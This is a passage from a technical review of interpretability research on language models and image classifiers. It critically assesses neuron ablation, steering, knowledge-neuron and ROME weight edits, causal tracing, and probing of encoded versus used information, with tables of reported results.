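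They then multiplied the activations of each group by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4. The table gives the accuracy of the field for which they had selected the neurons. The last column gives the accuracy after they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero.

| Field | × 0 | × 0.5 | Unaltered | × 2 | × 4 | Random × 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 82.8 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 23.7 | 24.2 | 17.5 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
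| Year | 46.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 35.1 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI (a paper's permanent identifier) | 55.2 | 57.3 | 54.6 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Chen and colleagues regard the drops in accuracy after amplification as the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. The largest drop is weak evidence for this, because quadrupling the activations of the title neurons also lowered accuracy to zero for authors and 2.4% for DOIs, which suggests that the model had stopped producing sensible references. Doubling the activations is more informative, since it lowered accuracy modestly on all five fields. But the study never amplified random neurons, so amplifying any group of neurons might lower accuracy in the same way.

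Switching the neurons off improved titles and authors by about six points each, barely changed DOIs, and made years and venues worse. Each condition covered at most 100 references, so six points is about six references. Surprisingly, zeroing at most 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the title score by 16 points. Even a slight disturbance may change which references the model writes, in which case differences of a few points mean little.

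### What the size of the response adds

Adding a single large amount to a neuron's activation gives only one point on a curve. Suppose two neurons normally have activations between 0 and 2, and adding 100 to either one raises a margin by 4.

| Amount added | 2 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of neuron C, which grows steadily | 0.08 | 2 | 4 |
| Effect of neuron D, which starts at 60 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

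Clamping neurons C and D at an extreme value makes them look equally important. The rest of the curve shows that C has a small effect at natural values and D has none.

Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured such curves for randomly chosen neurons in several models, including BERT and Llama 2. For factual questions that the model answered correctly, they shifted one activation by up to 10 in either direction and recorded the probability of the right answer. With shifts of up to 2, the size of the shift and the change in probability had a correlation of at least 0.95 for 88% to 97% of neurons, depending on the model. The slope of the fitted line is the neuron's empirical gradient. The relation became less linear as the shifts grew.

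Near-linearity over small shifts is not very surprising, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough interval. A nearly linear effect can also be small, and in Llama 2 the slopes of single neurons were tiny. Zhao and colleagues chose the limit of 10 because most activations in these models fall within it, but a neuron that normally stays between 0 and 2 is outside its usual range well before that limit.

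They also shifted up to 4,096 neurons at once, each in the direction that should make the right answer more probable. For shifts of up to 0.5, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of at least 0.7. For shifts of up to 2, the correlation stayed above 0.8 in BERT but was only somewhat above 0.5 in Llama 2 7B. Adding up single-neuron slopes can therefore predict the combined effect poorly when many neurons are shifted far.

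A curve can also show where steering starts to damage the replies. After the catalogue neurons failed, Chawla and Dhiman selected a neuron in Qwen3.5-4B whose activation differed between guarded and eager replies. Three AI models rated new replies for emotional distance from 1 to 5, without being told which ones came from the altered model. At a push of 0.3, one rater's average rose from 1.17 to 2.92, while the same push on three random neurons gave 1.50 to 1.83. Distance mostly kept rising up to a push of 0.4, then levelled off at 0.5, where the replies became vaguer instead of colder.

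Pushing this neuron the other way made the character warmer. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for effects in opposite directions. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports a stronger case, in which a model called nonexistent software tools in 53.4% of tests. Pushing a selected group of neurons one way lowered this rate to zero, and pushing it the other way raised it to 88.6%. As a control, pushing the same number of random neurons in the same layers gave 58.0%. Pushing the neurons with the largest weights in a probe did no better than the controls.

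These experiments are good evidence that particular write vectors can control a behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because even a push of 0.3 may be many times a neuron's usual contribution. Chawla and Dhiman's selection score measures the natural difference between guarded and eager replies in the same units as the push, but they do not report its value for their neuron.

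Arora and colleagues stayed closer to natural values. On prompts about state capitals, they scaled one neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital (such as Austin) to the state (such as Texas). The neuron was never more than twice as active as usual, so the result supports a claim about its role in answering these prompts.

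Researchers who want to clamp a neuron within its natural range should record that range on texts similar to the test prompts, because a value that is common in French may never occur in computer code. If a high but natural value changes the output as predicted, the neuron can produce that effect at an activation it reaches in normal use. If only a much larger value does so, the result is evidence about the write vector and the later layers, but the neuron's ordinary role is still unknown.

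## Changing weights instead of activations

Editing a model's weights affects every later run, whereas clamping or patching a neuron affects only the runs in which the researcher overwrites its activation. Researchers have used weight edits to replace single facts in language models, and some have taken a successful edit as evidence that the edited weights stored the fact.

### How a weight edit changes a neuron's contribution

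A neuron with activation a and write vector w adds aw to the residual stream. Multiplying the write vector by β makes the neuron add a(βw), which equals (βa)w, so the effect is the same as multiplying the activation by β at every token of every input. Setting the write vector to zero is equivalent to zero ablation on all text.

| Edit | What the neuron adds afterwards | Matching intervention on activations |
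|---|---|---|
| Multiply w by β | βaw | Scale the activation by β everywhere |
| Add a vector u to w | aw + au | Add u to the residual stream in proportion to the activation |
| Change the input weights | a′w | Change the activation by an amount that depends on the text |

Changing a neuron's input weights usually changes when it activates. Suppose a neuron activates on plural subjects and promotes "are". If a researcher replaces its input weights with those of a neuron that activates on French text, it will promote "are" in French text and stop responding to plural subjects. An exception is multiplying a gated neuron's linear weights rᵢ by β while leaving the gate unchanged. This only multiplies the activation by β, so it is equivalent to scaling the write vector by β.

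A researcher can also edit all the write vectors of an MLP block together. Let W be the matrix whose columns are the write vectors, and let a now stand for the list of all the activations, so that the block's output is Wa. A rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors, ucᵀ, to W:

(W + ucᵀ)a = Wa + (c · a)u

After the edit, the block also adds the fixed vector u, multiplied by a number that depends on the activations, so the edit works like steering with a strength that varies with the text. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, use the same identity for attention blocks to turn training weights into searching for the best edit to a model's activations.

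### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for MLP neurons responsible for single facts in BERT. They used 27,738 facts, each with several differently worded prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". For each prompt, they scored every neuron with a method called integrated gradients:

score = ā × (average of ∂P/∂a as a goes from 0 to ā)

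Here P is the probability of the correct answer and ā is the neuron's normal activation at the blank. They selected the neurons whose score on a prompt was more than a fifth of the highest, then kept only those that recurred across most prompts for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

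Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The same operations on neurons chosen only for their large activations lowered the probability by 1.5% and 1.3%, respectively.

The suppression result is less independent of the selection than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected neurons for roughly the effect they later measured. A neuron's score is the average slope of P multiplied by the change in the neuron's activation. This product is the total change in P, so the score equals P(ā) − P(0), the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. In practice, Dai and colleagues must have varied many neurons together, because they needed only 13.3 seconds per fact, so the scores only approximate this effect.

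Yavuz's 12 neurons had large effects when zeroed but carried a nearly constant signal, whereas the activations of Dai's neurons varied with the text. Across all the facts, a fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both its subject and its answer (such as Ireland and Dublin), with the answer blanked out. The average was 0.019 on texts chosen only for mentioning the subject and −0.018 on random text.

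To change a fact, Dai and colleagues edited the write vectors of its neurons:

new w = w − t + 8t′

where t and t′ are BERT's word embeddings for the old and new answers. BERT's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. With the same number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0%.

This comparison does not show that the chosen neurons had stored the old answer. The edit writes the new answer into the neuron, so it can work on any neuron that is active on the prompt. Many of the random neurons may be almost inactive on that prompt, so their new write vectors would add almost nothing. A stricter control would edit neurons that are equally active but unrelated to the fact.

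Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. The edit for places of birth roughly doubled perplexity on that relation, from 1,450 to 2,996, but raised it by only 1.1% on other relations. The edit for places of work raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and by 10% on others. These effects were fairly specific, but higher perplexity means only that the model predicts the answers less well, which does not establish that the information has gone.

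### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) began with whole layers rather than neurons. They used causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", restored some internal values from the clean run, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

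Over 1,000 facts, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. When the researchers restored hidden states but held the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the effect of the lower-layer states depends on the MLP blocks in between.

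Noise may exaggerate the MLP effect, as Zhang and Nanda later found with GPT-2 XL. Causal tracing also identifies a range of layers more than a single layer. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, an online investigation of the method, causal tracing restores ten adjacent MLP layers at once, whereas the editing method changes only one.

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats one MLP block as a key-value store. The key, k, lists all the block's activations at the subject's last token, and the value is the block's output, Wk. In this scheme, a fact involves every neuron in the block, unlike in Dai and colleagues' account.

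To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME needs a key and a new value. The key k* is the average of the activations at the subject's last token over texts with random openings. A gradient search then finds the value v*. This is a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token, without much change to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". The last step changes the weights:

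new W = W + u(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with u = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The matrix C records how activations in the block vary together on Wikipedia text. Of all the edits that make the output for k* exactly v*, the formula gives the one that changes the outputs for other typical keys least. For the Space Needle, the edit has the same effect as intervening on activations by overwriting the block's output with v*.

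For example, suppose a block has two neurons, C is the identity matrix, k* is (2, 1), and d is the required change in output. The denominator is 2² + 1² = 5, so the edit adds 2d/5 to the first neuron's write vector and d/5 to the second's. For the edited subject, the output changes by 2 × 2d/5 + 1 × d/5 = d, as intended. For a subject with the key (1, −2), the two changes cancel. For a subject with the key (2, 0), the output changes by 4d/5, so most of the edit also applies to a subject it wasn't meant for.

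Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements. They counted how often the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and how often the old answer remained more probable for similar subjects, for which it was still correct.

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | The same with rephrased prompts (%) | Old answer kept for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
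| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME's score of 100% is weak evidence about storage, because the search chooses v* to produce the new answer. The other two columns are more informative. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model also described him as a physician in other contexts, but it did not change the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in middle layers, which matched the tracing results on average. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had understood where and how the model stores facts.

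ROME was meant for studying single facts, and spillover may be one reason it works poorly with many. *ALOE* (2026) tested ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, on two Llama models. Both methods lost almost all their effectiveness after a long series of edits.

### Tracing and the best layer to edit

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where that fact has the largest tracing effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that the model GPT-J completed correctly. It scored each edit by how much the new answer's probability rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

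In layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate partly explains this result. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, including rephrased prompts, and with other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained much less. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. The tracing effect never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. The clearest relationship appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer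 despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose the MLP block in layer 5 adds 3 to the margin of "Seattle" over "Paris", the block in layer 9 adds nothing, and no other component affects the margin.

| Block | Fall in the margin if the block is ablated before any edit | Margin after an edit that makes the block subtract 8 |
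|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 3 | −8 |
| Layer 9 | 0 | −5 |

Both edits make the model answer "Paris", but only the block in layer 5 contributed to the original answer.

Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, we would expect edits to succeed in many layers, so this result does not refute their account. But it does mean that a successful edit in a particular layer gives little reason to think the old fact was stored there.

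Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, offer another explanation for the mismatch. They show that an intervention can change the output as if it had changed a particular feature, when it has actually activated a dormant pathway, much like the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe. They link this effect to rank-one fact editing. If an edit works this way, its success shows what the later layers can respond to, not how the model recalled the fact before the edit.

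Hase and colleagues still consider tracing informative about where a forward pass carries information, and they credit it with drawing attention to the subject's last token. Park and Jo (2026) support that part of the original account in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They found the same early-to-middle MLP site in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens in several steps instead of writing from left to right. The site was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Edits to those models also worked best at the subject's last token, but the best layers only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly.

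*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports closer agreement between tracing and editing in models that process speech as well as text. Layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better and more specific edits. This comparison covers a few combinations of layers and words, so it doesn't contradict the finding that tracing barely predicts whether edits succeed for individual facts.

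### Facts or word patterns

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the edited weights contain facts. They applied Dai's selection method to a rule of grammar, the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. The method selected the plural neuron for every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those".

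Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", including some the researchers had not used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but occurs more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule.

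The effects were also too small to change many answers. Suppression reversed BERT's choice in at most 5.2% of the grammatical tests. An earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite found that editing facts through knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changed answers far more reliably, but often only for one wording. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a "toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLP weights store "token expression patterns" and that it is a mistake to call these patterns knowledge.

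There is good evidence that ROME does not change everything a person would infer from the new fact, but this evidence is less decisive about how the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues had already stated that their edits work in only one direction. If an unedited model stores "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", an edit to one should not change the other, even if it changes exactly the right weights. Finding neurons for grammar also doesn't rule out neurons for facts, since the same blocks may handle both.

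*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a related concern about negation. The researchers edited a model to change an actress's native language from French to English, and the model then continued with "English" even when the prompt read "is not". They suspect that edits often rely on shortcuts from the subject to the target word that have little to do with meaning.

The storage view is still common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a study of how MLP blocks can store facts efficiently, cites the work on knowledge neurons and ROME among its "strong empirical evidence" that MLP blocks store facts. The editing results support this view less well than the tracing results do, because an edit can easily override other layers.

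In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested Dai's selection method on the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. The method selected much the same neurons for 20 prompts about different facts, and eight neurons were each selected for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Zeroing the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons adjust predictions in general and do not store particular facts.

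A rise is unexpected, because a high score should mean that zeroing the neuron lowers the probability. Interactions among the 20 neurons, or a ranking that ignored the sign of the score, could explain the rise. The finding covers one block of a small model, whereas Dai and colleagues searched all of BERT's layers and kept only neurons that recurred across rewordings of a fact, so their neurons may well be more specific.

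### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch asked how well an edit can work at a location with no special connection to the behaviour. They studied attention heads and truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, not neurons and facts. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads to tell true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then steered each selected head along the difference between its average outputs for true and false answers.

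With this method, steering the selected heads produced more truthful and informative answers than steering random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering the random sets often had no noticeable effect.

But the probe and the steering direction came from the same activations. At a head where the probe was inaccurate, the direction may have been mostly noise, which put the random heads at a disadvantage. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best rank-one edit for each set of heads. The trained edits worked about as well at the selected heads as training all the heads did, and they often worked just as well at the random heads.

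Sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom, so the researchers repeated the search on single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five allowed edits as effective as training all the heads, and none of the five had an accurate probe. At most one of the five could be the only place where truthfulness is stored, even though editing each of them worked.

The selected heads still had a small advantage when the researchers measured the probabilities of fixed multiple-choice answers instead of the text the model wrote. They may therefore have some connection to how the model represents truth, but Wang and Veitch do not regard this as rigorous evidence of localisation. A general behaviour such as truthfulness may also be easier to produce from an arbitrary place than a single fact is. The nearest comparison for facts is ROME's success in almost every layer of GPT-J, which suggests that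 facts can also be edited from many places.

This makes a random-location control much more demanding than in the ablation studies, because the researcher has to search as hard for a good edit at the random locations as at the chosen one. Testing an unoptimised edit elsewhere is not enough, and neither is Dai's comparison with random neurons that may be inactive.

### What happens to the old fact

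Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that a model's original answer is often easy to recover after an edit, though it should be difficult to recover if the edit had replaced the stored fact. They trained a single mask to work across thousands of different ROME edits. The mask sets a fixed selection of weights in the edited layer to zero, so that the model again prefers the original answer. They then tested it on edits to facts outside its training set.

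| Model | Weights removed from the edited layer (%) | New edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 68 |

The mask could not have learned the original answers to these new facts, so the edited model must still have contained information about them. This does not prove that the information was in another layer. ROME adds a term to the old weights, so removing the entries where that term is large may partly undo the edit while leaving most of the old weights in place.

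Holmov and colleagues also measured what each layer added to the logit of the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited block's contribution was 35 times its usual size, and the contributions of later attention layers rose sharply. Later MLP blocks contributed about as much to the new answer as they had to the original one. The researchers conclude that edits suppress the old fact by drawing too much attention to the new signal. ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38% when the mask was active during editing. They call the masked weights necessary, although some edits can apparently succeed without them.

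*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting edits, compares how a model processes one prompt before and after an edit. The researchers converted the residual stream into token scores after each layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a token associated with South Africa first entered the unedited model's top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is only one example, but it fits the view that the edit adds a strong new signal instead of reusing the route by which the model recalled the old answer.

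### From an effective edit to a claim about storage

A successful edit shows that changing the weights in one place changes the model's behaviour on the prompts tested. The claim that the behaviour is stored there implies that the original weights helped to produce it, so the evidence has to come from the unedited model. Ablation and patching can provide such evidence. For facts, the best evidence is that restoring middle MLP outputs at the subject's last token brings back much of the correct answer's probability, and that the same site recurs in newer models.

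Even this supports a weaker claim than "stored" suggests. The MLP outputs may carry information that the model needs to identify the subject, while other components supply the fact itself. Several layers may also contribute to the same fact, as the tracing results for GPT-J indicate. Wang and Veitch point out that a strong claim of localisation would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary, and an edit cannot show either unless it is compared with other locations.

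How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a model to give a company's new name needs only an edit that works and has few side effects. Dai and colleagues chose relations such as place of birth for their erasure tests because these relations often involve sensitive personal information. For erasing such information, lowering the probability of an answer is not enough, because the information may remain in the edited layer or elsewhere, and another prompt or a further edit may recover it.

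## Correlation and intervention tested on the same neurons

Some researchers have measured both what a neuron's activation predicts and how changing that activation affects the model. They distinguish encoded information, which a probe can recover from the activations, from used information, which affects the model's output. If encoded information were usually also used, researchers could replace many interventions with recordings of activations, which take less compute. The results are mixed and depend heavily on which output the researchers measured and how much they changed the activations.

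### Selective units in image classifiers

An influential early comparison concerned image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image matter more than other units. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and two convolutional networks to classify photographs. In the convolutional networks, a unit was a feature map, which applies one detector at every position in the image. They scored each unit as follows:

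selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average on all other classes. The score is 1 if the unit activates on only one class and 0 if its average is the same for every class.

The researchers then set units to zero and measured the increase in loss on test images. In the digit network, this increase had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with selectivity. In one of the photograph networks, trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. A unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score, so the researchers repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts information about all classes, and found similar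 results. They concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes had hidden the damage. One unit in their network for recognising 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Since every class had the same number of test images, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points.

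More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Selectivity predicted a unit's largest effect on any single class well, but did not predict its effect on overall accuracy. The largest of 365 measured differences tends to be sizeable by chance, even for an unimportant unit. The match between the classes that lost accuracy and the images that activated the unit is more convincing. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs.

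The two findings are compatible. A unit's selectivity for bedrooms suggests that it may affect the recognition of bedrooms, and overall loss is a poor test of that effect. Neither study shows whether a network needs to learn selective units, because ablation only reveals what a trained network relies on, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn selectivity, and it sometimes impaired them.

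Noise can also hide a relationship between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from ablating it. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated MLP neurons in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well it still predicted the text of correct solutions to maths problems. Rankings of neurons by their effects on two separate halves of the data had a correlation of 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. By a standard formula from test theory, the single-neuron measurements would correlate at only about √0.059, or 0.24, with the true effects, so selectivity could predict a neuron's importance perfectly and still appear to predict it weakly. Mishra's measure also averages over all the tokens of the reasoning, so it may miss larger effects on particular tokens.

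### Removing grammatical information from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared the information a language model encodes with the information it uses. They removed a property from BERT's last hidden state and measured how well the model still predicted words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on from the hidden state, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated these steps until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

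The table gives their results in percent. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Most common label | Probe | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
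| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues report that a probe's accuracy for a property was unrelated to the property's importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties, and the baselines differ greatly. The probe's 93.5% accuracy for types of name is only 7.4 points better than guessing the most common label, while its 76.0% for grammatical relations is 64.6 points better. Ranking the properties by this improvement instead gives a correlation of 0.77 with the fall in word-prediction accuracy when a property is removed. The fall also follows the number of removed directions exactly, so it partly measures how much of the hidden state the researchers deleted.

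The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can encode information without using it. A probe found them far more accurately than guessing would, but removing them did not hurt word prediction. That test was easy because BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5. Removing phrase boundaries from middle layers also did some harm, so the model may have used the information before the last layer.

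As with the image classifiers, the effect varied widely around the average. When the researchers removed information about the 12 parts of speech and hid the words, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

The removal method has since improved. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested the original method on three tasks, and on two of them, random removal did more damage than removing the property. This did not happen with two more precise methods.

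Recent studies have found the same gap in other models between the information a model encodes and the information it uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They analyzed features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those that most affected the model's answer. Ablating the features in both groups changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features.

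### Three rankings of the same coordinates

Elazar and colleagues removed directions that run across many coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov made the comparison for individual coordinates of the hidden state, which they call neurons, though these are not MLP neurons. Multilingual BERT's hidden state has 768 of them for each word. The study covered 13 grammatical attributes, such as gender and tense, in nine languages and three layers. Not every language has every attribute, so this gave 156 combinations of attribute, language and layer.

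In each setting, the researchers ranked the coordinates in three ways:

- Linear: rank the coordinates by their weights in a linear probe, much as Dalvi and colleagues did.
- Gaussian: assume that the coordinates follow a normal distribution for each label, and repeatedly add the coordinate that most improves a classifier built on this assumption.
- Probeless: rank the coordinates by how much their averages differ between labels, without training a classifier.

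For an attribute with two labels, such as masculine and feminine, the Probeless score of coordinate i is

rᵢ = |qᵢ(masculine) − qᵢ(feminine)|

where qᵢ is the coordinate's average over all words with that label.

A ranking may appear good only because the probe that produced it is good. Antverg and Belinkov therefore trained both the linear and the Gaussian probe on the top coordinates of every ranking, and of random and reversed rankings. In about half the settings, one of the probes did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate with few coordinates, but it was also better at memorising random labels, so part of its accuracy probably came from recognising words.

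Among rankings tested with the same probe, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of coordinates. Even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The Linear ranking was better for larger sets, and Probeless usually came third.

The researchers then intervened on the top coordinates to test whether the model used them. They did this only in English, Spanish and French, because they needed software that could analyse the words the model produced. They altered the coordinates at every word with the attribute and let the remaining layers predict the word. The word was in the model's input, so the model normally reproduced it. The error rate is the share of words it no longer reproduced. A new word counted as correct if it had the same dictionary form as the original but a different value of the attribute. For tense, "made" is a correct replacement for "makes",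 but "make" and "prepared" are not.

They compared zero ablation with a shift towards the other label:

new hᵢ = hᵢ + αᵢ (qᵢ(other label) − qᵢ(current label))

The multiplier αᵢ was 8 for the highest-ranked coordinate and fell to 0 for the lowest. For Spanish gender in layer 2, the two interventions had very different effects when applied to the same top 50 coordinates of the Probeless ranking.

| Intervention | Error rate (%) | Correct gender changes (%) |
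|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1 | 0 |
| Shift towards the other gender | 49 | 37 |

Zeroing was uninformative in most settings, and a researcher who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model does not use these coordinates for gender. Zeroing about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not change the output. When zeroing more did cause errors, the model mostly produced common words or meaningless punctuation. In some settings, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked ones.

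One likely reason is that zeroing removes evidence for one gender without adding evidence for the other, and the remaining coordinates still identify the original word. Shifting does add that evidence, but at the top coordinate the shift is eight times the average difference between the genders, which may push the coordinate well outside its normal range. Smaller multipliers produced few correct changes. The result is therefore good evidence that these coordinates can control gender, but weaker evidence that the model relies on differences of ordinary size.

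The best ranking for probing was not the best for changing words. The table gives the share of correct changes in layer 12, with the number of shifted coordinates in brackets. The researchers chose this number because shifting more coordinates added little.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
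| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

Probeless gave the most correct changes in 19 of the 24 settings in this test, Linear in five and Gaussian in none. Probeless had a smaller advantage in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where it was ahead in 11 settings, Linear was ahead in eight, and the two tied in the other five.

However, the design of the test favours Probeless. The shift is proportional to the difference between the label averages, and Probeless selects the coordinates where this difference is largest. It therefore tends to shift the hidden state further than another ranking with the same number of coordinates. Probeless also caused more errors of other kinds, as expected from a larger shift. A fairer comparison would shift the hidden state by the same total amount for each ranking. This objection applies less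 to the finding that the Gaussian ranking did worse than the Linear ranking, although the Linear ranking shares more of its top coordinates with Probeless.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded and used information overlap but are not the same. The overlap is considerable. In multilingual BERT, the three rankings shared more top coordinates than they would by chance, and shifting the top coordinates of any ranking worked better than shifting random ones.

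### Written descriptions tested by patching

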